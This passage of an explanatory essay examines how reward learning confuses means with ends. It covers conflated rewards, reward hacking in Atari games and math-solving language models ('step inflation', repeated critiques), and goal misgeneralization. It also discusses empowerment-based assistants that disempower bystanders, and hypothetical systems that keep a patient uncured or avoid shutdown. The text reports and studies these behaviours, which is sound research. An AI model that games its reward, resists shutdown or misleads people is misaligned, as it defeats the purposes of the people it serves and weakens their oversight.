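| Stay at work for ever | 5 | −1 |

The program keeps Owen at work, which is the worst possible plan. The holiday still has by far the largest reward in the program's record, but anyone who takes it then earns nothing for about 100 days.

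With these numbers, staying at work becomes the better plan once the reward for work exceeds 0.99 a day, which is much less than 5 and corresponds to a degree of conflation of just over 2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem shows more generally that, however slight the conflation, as long as it doesn't shrink to nothing, the program chooses the worst plan when the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

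Potential shaping rewards a program for the means but only guides it along the route a person would take, because it takes back what it gives. A conflated reward gives Owen something for every day he spends at work and never takes it back, so it can lead a program off that route. Marklund and colleagues mention 2024 work by Brad Knox and others on a learned reward that, like shaping, subtracts the value of the present situation. In theory this leaves the best plans unchanged, but programs trained on an approximate learned version did poorly.

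### Why training on human choices records value

Designers don't intend to record value as reward, and in some cases they only need to record the end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a designer can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to everything else, since a player cares about keeping the queen only as far as it helps to win. For most of what people want, nobody can write such a list, so designers try to learn the reward from people's choices.

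In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017, people look at pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A program then searches for the reward that best explains the picks. It assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip, and picks the first clip with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(total in first clip − total in second clip)))

But people also think about where a clip is heading. Van Roy illustrates this with a robot on a grid that has treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. If people counted only what happens in a clip, they would be indifferent between a clip of the robot moving towards the treasure and one of it moving away, as long as it reaches the treasure in neither. Real people would prefer the first. The program can account for this preference only by giving the squares near the treasure a reward of their own.

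Marklund and colleagues work out what happens if a person scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. Suppose the clips are one step long, and someone who wants what Owen wants compares a clip in which he works a second day with one in which he goes on holiday. The end states have values of 97.1 and 99.0. The difference is 1.97, because if Owen puts off the holiday he has one unpleasant day and loses one day of his average reward (1 + 0.97). The person therefore picks the holiday only about 88 per cent of the time.

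The program infers that a holiday is better than a day's work by 1.97, when the true difference is 101. It infers from choices between waiting and starting work that a day's work is better than a day of waiting by 97.1, when it is actually worse by 1. In its record, which matches the value column of the table above, staying at work earns 97.1 a day and the intended cycle only 1.9.

The paper's second theorem proves this for all clips of this kind, provided the choices link all the states together. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so collecting more choices only makes the program more confident in the wrong reward. The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, where the program picks the worst plan for almost any prize worth working for. If the chance of work is 1 in 100 and a day's work costs 1, this happens once the holiday is worth slightly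 more than 1.01.

Longer clips would help somewhat, because more of the actual rewards would fall inside them, but the program would still learn a mixture of reward and value. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy have proposed changing the program's assumption so that it also accounts for the value of the last state.

This error has a different source from the ambiguity that Fu and colleagues describe. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person plans ahead, so it could attribute Owen's work to the holiday, even if it can't be sure that it should. A program that assumes people count only what is in the clip can explain his work only by assigning a reward to something in the clip. Skalse and Abate found that such wrong assumptions often lead to serious errors. If a program assumes that choices are partly random, it still ranks plans correctly when it is wrong about how random they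 are, but Skalse and Abate could not guarantee this for any other mistake about the person.

### When the mistake does serious harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the three-state example so sensitive. Some states, such as Owen's holiday, offer a high reward, but nobody can visit them often. Other states, such as work, have a high value and are easy to visit repeatedly, but their own reward is well below average.

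The same mistaken reward can be harmless when work comes up often. Suppose it comes up every day, so that Owen waits one day, works the next and has a holiday on the third. A program that gives work a reward of 5 counts 105 over this intended three-day cycle, or 35 a day. It counts only 5 a day for staying at work, so it sends Owen on holiday. With these numbers, the reward of 5 keeps him from his holidays only if the daily chance of work is below about 1 in 19.

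Common means fit the two features fairly well. Ruth can work overtime almost any Saturday, but she can set up the trust for her children only once. A program that gave her even a modest reward for each day of overtime might never set up the trust, because doing so would end the overtime. If she enjoys the work, though, the second feature is missing and the mistake does her less harm.

Marklund and colleagues prove their first theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be a neat blend of reward and value. They still expect considerations about the future to influence it heavily.

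Their only practical example is hypothetical, an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, then for longer and longer. A program that learned its reward from therapists' choices might value each short success for its own sake. A cure would end these successes, because the patient would no longer need the therapist. By its own measure, the program would do best if the patient kept resisting for a minute and never got better.

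A system that a person wants to shut down could fall into a similar trap. If it has learned to value the steps towards being off themselves, it may keep taking those steps and stay on.

### Ladders, boats and keys

The clearest real cases come from video games, and most of them are now old. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned partly from human choices. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key that is needed to finish the level. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ends the game, but the agent could stand on the top rung indefinitely, so the case has both features that Marklund and colleagues identify.

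In another of these games, *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching anyone. It sometimes jumped up at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues attributed the misses to a separate fault, a reward for almost succeeding.

A designer can make the same mistake when writing a reward by hand. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a boat-racing game whose agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted it to finish laps quickly, but it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had found much the same in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it without arriving. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999,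 would have subtracted as much reward for each move away as it added for the move closer.

An agent can also go wrong even when its reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agents earned a reward only for opening a chest, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so picking up every key helped them earn more reward. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

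| Case | Where the reward went | Where the means became an end |
|---|---|---|
| Atari ladder | To states that people's choices favoured | In the learned reward |
| Boat race | To targets on the course | In the designers' reward |
| Keys and chests | To opened chests only | In the agent's behaviour |

The difference matters for preventing the mistake. A better model of human choice might have got the agent off the ladder, but it would not have helped the agents that collected keys, since nobody had rewarded them for collecting keys. Those agents lacked experience of mazes with plentiful keys.

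### Paying language models by the step

Recent evidence comes from language models trained to solve mathematical problems. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, which gives the model little guidance on a long problem. Many researchers therefore add a *process reward model*, a second program that scores each step of the solution. The steps are a means to the answer, and the model can usually add more of them.

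Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training can collapse almost at once when a model's reward is the sum of its step scores. In one solution they analyse, the model wrote three steps explaining its approach, then six carrying out the calculation, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the opening steps more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model ended up writing only the opening steps and never solved the problem.

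The remedy was to score a solution from any point on by its worst remaining step, instead of by the sum of the step scores. Writing extra good steps could then no longer raise the score. With this change, training on step scores came close to the results of training on checked answers, in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Adding a small share of rewards for answers that a program could check improved the results further.

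Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a solution has four steps and one is wrong, so 75 per cent are right. If the model splits one of the right steps into seven trivial ones, 9 steps out of 10 are right, but the answer is no better. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learned to do this when the average made up 40 per cent of their reward, and calls it *step inflation*. Under another scoring rule, the models put everything into a single step. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites several other studies that found models padding or shrinking their solutions with no gain in accuracy.

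*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured the means and the end separately. The researchers trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them, with one reward for critiques that resembled human ones and another for the outcome. At first the critique reward was based on how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers changed the measure, but later in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its critique reward rose implausibly high while its outcome reward fell.

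These studies support only half of Marklund and colleagues' argument, the claim that a system will collect a reward for a repeatable means and neglect the end. They don't test whether a reward learned from people's choices comes to include the value of means, because the researchers chose to reward the steps.

Designers usually respond with penalties. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earns 1, a well-known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other answer earns partial credit for its steps. Models often repeat early steps that reliably earn credit, so the scorer also subtracts 0.3 for repetition. This penalty stops one kind of repetition, but Marklund and colleagues use their AI therapist example to make a general objection to such fixes. The therapist's provider would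 notice the endless one-minute exercises and correct them, but the program might then settle on another of the patient's intermediate goals, which the provider would also have to find and correct.

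## Ways to learn or serve ends that behaviour leaves uncertain

Penalising each mistaken reward doesn't fix the cause, which is that the program has only one number to record everything a person seeks. Some researchers have added a second number for what the person expects to happen next. Others have built assistants that supply the means to people's goals without trying to work out what those goals are.

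### Separating the reward from the prospect

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, change what the program assumes when a person compares two fragments of behaviour. It scores each fragment by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(last state)

The r terms are the rewards for what happens inside the fragment, and V is the person's estimate of the reward to come after it ends. The program learns r and V together from the person's choices, then uses only r to decide what to do.

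Someone comparing two fragments of a chess game will usually prefer the one in which their side captures the opponent's queen. With the bootstrapped return, the program can treat the capture as raising V, the estimated future reward, and reserve the reward itself for winning.

The program can tell r from V by comparing fragments that end in the same state, because V then cancels out. In the example of Owen, who waits for work, works and goes on holiday, being at work has a reward of −1 and a value of 97.1. Waiting today and being at work tomorrow scores 0 + 97.1, while working today and being at work tomorrow scores −1 + 97.1. The scores differ by 1, which is the unpleasantness of a day's work.

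The person's estimate can also be wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right. They may prefer a fragment in which the robot moves left. The mistake affects V, but r still rewards only the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy prove this under two axioms. One is that some reward function ranks all possible futures as the person does. The other is that the person has beliefs about how the world continues after a fragment ends, and prefers one fragment to another exactly when, given those beliefs, they prefer the futures that would follow from it. Their *alignment theorem* then shows that some pair of r and V explains all the person's choices, and that in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does.

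The researchers tested the method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believes the robot can pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its error to 0.1 when the two fragments in each pair ended in different places. Learning was much slower with a larger V, and faster when both fragments ended in the same place.

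The slowdown is a problem for common means, which have large prospects and little or no reward. The simulated people chose by the same formula that the program assumed, so the experiment can't show whether real people judge fragments this way. The method assumes that the person's reward depends only on things the program can observe, and that the person has one fixed view of how the world works. The proof also requires a model of the future in which the effects of any fragment eventually wear off, which fits poorly with choices such as whether to have a child.

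To find out whether Ruth wants money for its own sake, the program would need her to compare a rich year with an ordinary one, buying nothing extra in either and ending both with the same savings. Few real choices look like this, so someone would have to ask her about imaginary ones.

### Inferring one want from another

V shows that Owen expects good things after a day's work, but not which things. De Font-Reaulx argues that a program should record the links between a person's wants and use them to infer wants that the person has never acted on. For example, he wants no scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to act on that want. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone wants, such as health.

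Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −10 to −4, so it is worth 6 to her, only because it makes flu less likely. A program with this information can predict that she would value a new spray at 9 if she believed it cut the risk to 1 per cent, although nobody has seen her choose one. If she learns that this winter's vaccine doesn't work, the value of vaccination drops to 0. A program that had recorded a reward for vaccination itself would keep booking appointments.

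The wish to avoid flu is also easy to infer from the vaccination, because vaccination has few other purposes. But a program that linked Ruth's earnings to all four of her possible goals would still learn very little from one Saturday of overtime. It would at least not record the overtime as something she enjoys, and it would predict that she might stop if her children no longer needed the money.

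Applying the proposal also requires knowing what people believe, and beliefs can be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if they want to only because they think smoking is nearly harmless. Recording that the desire depends on the belief shows when this question arises, but does not answer it. He gives a formula for calculating such values but reports no experiment.

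### People who are still learning which means work

A young man who wants a deposit for a flat might try lottery tickets, a friend's business and a savings account before he finds what works. An observer who assumes he thought carefully before buying the tickets may conclude that the young man loves gambling.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which options are best. In one of their models, the person's average loss from not having chosen the best option all along shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. When the person faces the same options each time, the observer's total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the person's own.

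But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. A film-goer who tries several genres and settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable. An observer can recover these values in another model, in which people keep choosing partly at random and their estimates of the options improve over time. Her occasional choices of other genres then show how much worse she finds them.

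This helps more with mistaken means than with hidden ends. When one act leads to another, the researchers' guarantees concern the value of each act, which includes everything the person expects to follow from it. An observer who learned that value perfectly would still not know whether the young man wanted savings or a flat.

### Assistants that don't infer the goal

An assistant may be able to help the young man even if his behaviour leaves his goals uncertain. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined *empowerment* as the most information a person's actions could carry about what happens next. Someone in a locked room has less empowerment than someone in the same room with a key, whatever either wants to do outside.

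Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to increase a version of empowerment based on what the person actually does. They tested the assistants in the cooking game Overcooked, with a program trained to imitate human players in the human's role. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Assistant that empowers | Assistant that infers the reward | Assistant that acts at random |
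|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, guessing the player's reward did more harm than moving at random. The researchers also proved that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do on average. The proof assumes that every pattern of goals is equally likely, which is not true of real human goals.

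They raise a serious objection themselves. A family that has a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The objection also applies to the young nobleman, because an assistant that counted his options would try to stop him from signing away his estates.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programmers. Coding assistants often write a long passage that goes wrong partway through because they guess what the programmer wants. The researchers used a language model to estimate the predictability of each passage in programs that people had written. They then trained an assistant to complete only the predictable part and stop where the next words became hard to guess.

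Predictable code resembles a common means. Programs with very different purposes need the same routine lines, so typing them reveals little about the programmer's purpose, and an assistant can write them without knowing it. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred an assistant that does this to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of what they had accepted. The study was small, and the method may suit coding unusually well because the programmer can see and delete every suggestion.

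An assistant that helps one person can also reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grids full of movable boxes. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure when it could freeze the bystander for three turns.

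The researchers then rewarded the assistant for both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the bystander's influence rose in 52 per cent and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less.

### Influence over things nobody cares about

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) prove that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment and still leave them unable to reach any of their goals. In their example, the person has one of four possible goals and three turns to act. The assistant can either give them a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or let them go to whichever goal they choose.

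With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing on each turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can reach any of the four on any of the three turns, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, even if only the goals matter to the person. Adding switches or turns increases the difference in empowerment.

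An alternative is to measure whether people could get what they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, estimate, for each possible goal, the probability C that the person would reach it if they were trying to, reduced for delay. They then combine these probabilities into what we can call *attainment-based power*. With the setting they favour, it is

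power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the board of switches scores nothing for any goal. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes each with probability one half, gives 0.

The measure also allows for people's mistakes. For example, a person might be 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one other option. The table ignores delay.

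| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Attainment-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. By the attainment measure, this person does best with 19 options, because on longer menus their mistakes outweigh the benefit of extra choice.

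Rewarding an assistant for making people's goals easy to recognise would not work either. If the control panel with the swapped wires made no other errors, it would reveal every goal but fulfil none. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that greater attainment-based power guarantees that a person's behaviour reveals at least a certain amount about their goal, but that no amount of revelation guarantees that the person can reach it.

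Attainment-based power depends on a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them. An assistant that influences the list could raise its score by choosing easy goals, a problem Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take up in separate work. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of simple cases suggests other unwelcome effects. An assistant that people rely on would usually let them pause it but not destroy it, and it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals.

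They add up power across people in a way that protects those who have least. At one setting, if four people can each choose only between two goals they are certain to reach, and one of them loses that choice, no gain to the other three can make up for it. This would restrain an assistant inclined to freeze bystanders, but would leave the user somewhat worse off.

### The same goods in different hands

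Heitzig and Potham took their idea of power from the economist Amartya Sen. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen criticised John Rawls for measuring how well off people are by their share of primary goods. He objected that this treats means as if they were what matters. People can do different things with the same goods because of differences such as their health, size and climate. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be.

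Suppose two people each have £30 a week for visiting friends. One takes a bus for £3 a trip, and the other uses a wheelchair and needs a taxi for £15 a trip. The same money buys the first person ten trips and the second person two.

This matters to observers as well as governments. If the wheelchair user works more overtime than her colleague, someone who doesn't know about the taxis may think she is fonder of money or has grander plans, when both only want to see their friends. How much of a common means people pursue depends on their ends and on how much of it they need for each one.

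Rawls replied in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and again in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He assumed that all citizens have at least the minimum capacities needed to cooperate in society over a whole life. He chose the primary goods by asking what such people need as free and equal citizens. If illness or accident leaves someone below the minimum, a legislature can provide medical care once it knows how common such cases are and what they cost. He thought that a standard of justice has to rest on information the public can check, and that comparing capabilities would require too much of it.

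In *Justice: Means versus Freedoms* (1990), a response to earlier versions of this defence, Sen argued that differences in what people can do with goods are widespread, not confined to a few hard cases. The wheelchair user may be well above Rawls's minimum and still pay five times as much to see a friend. But Rawls's point about information is strong. Anyone can check that two people have £30 each, whereas Heitzig and Potham's assistant would need an estimate of each person's chance of reaching every goal on the list. An assistant that knows one person well can estimate that person's chances better than a tax office can.

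### When asking helps

It is often easier to ask, and an answer may separate goals that lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose Ruth is asked why she works overtime and says that it is for her children. If she would say this 90 per cent of the time when it is true, and 30 per cent of the time under each of her other possible goals because it sounds good, her answer raises the probability that it is true from 25 to 50 per cent. This is much better evidence than one Saturday of overtime, though not as good as the trust. Suppose she says instead that she wants people to admire her. If she would admit this 20 per cent of the time when it is true, and say it only 1 per cent of the time otherwise, the probability rises from 25 to 87 per cent. An embarrassing answer, like a refusal of overtime, is stronger evidence because it is rare under the other goals.

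People can also be sincerely wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and often explained why they had preferred the face in their hand.

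These experiments concern small choices that people had no reason to think about beforehand. They give us reason to doubt Ruth's explanation of why she said yes last Saturday, when she may have been tired of saying no. They give us less reason to doubt what she says about a plan she has had for years, such as paying for her daughter's degree, because she can remember making it and will have taken steps towards it. Asking can also change the answer, as it did for the people who earned fewer jokes after thinking about how many they wanted.

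Users' approval is a poor substitute for asking them about their goals. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use language models, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. An assistant that learned from those ratings might please Ruth every evening while leaving her with less control over what her money is for.

Asking questions also has a drawback, because it interrupts people. Heitzig and Potham work out how often an assistant should ask for confirmation before carrying out an order it can't undo. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the result's value by 1 per cent, acting on the first order scores 0.89 out of 1. Asking for confirmation once raises the score to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958.

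An assistant should ask about a person's goal only if the answer would change what it does. Ruth's assistant can send her invoices and find her a better savings rate without knowing which of the four goals she has, because both would help with all of them. It should ask before moving her savings into a pension, which would suit early retirement but could leave her unable to withdraw the money when her daughter starts university.
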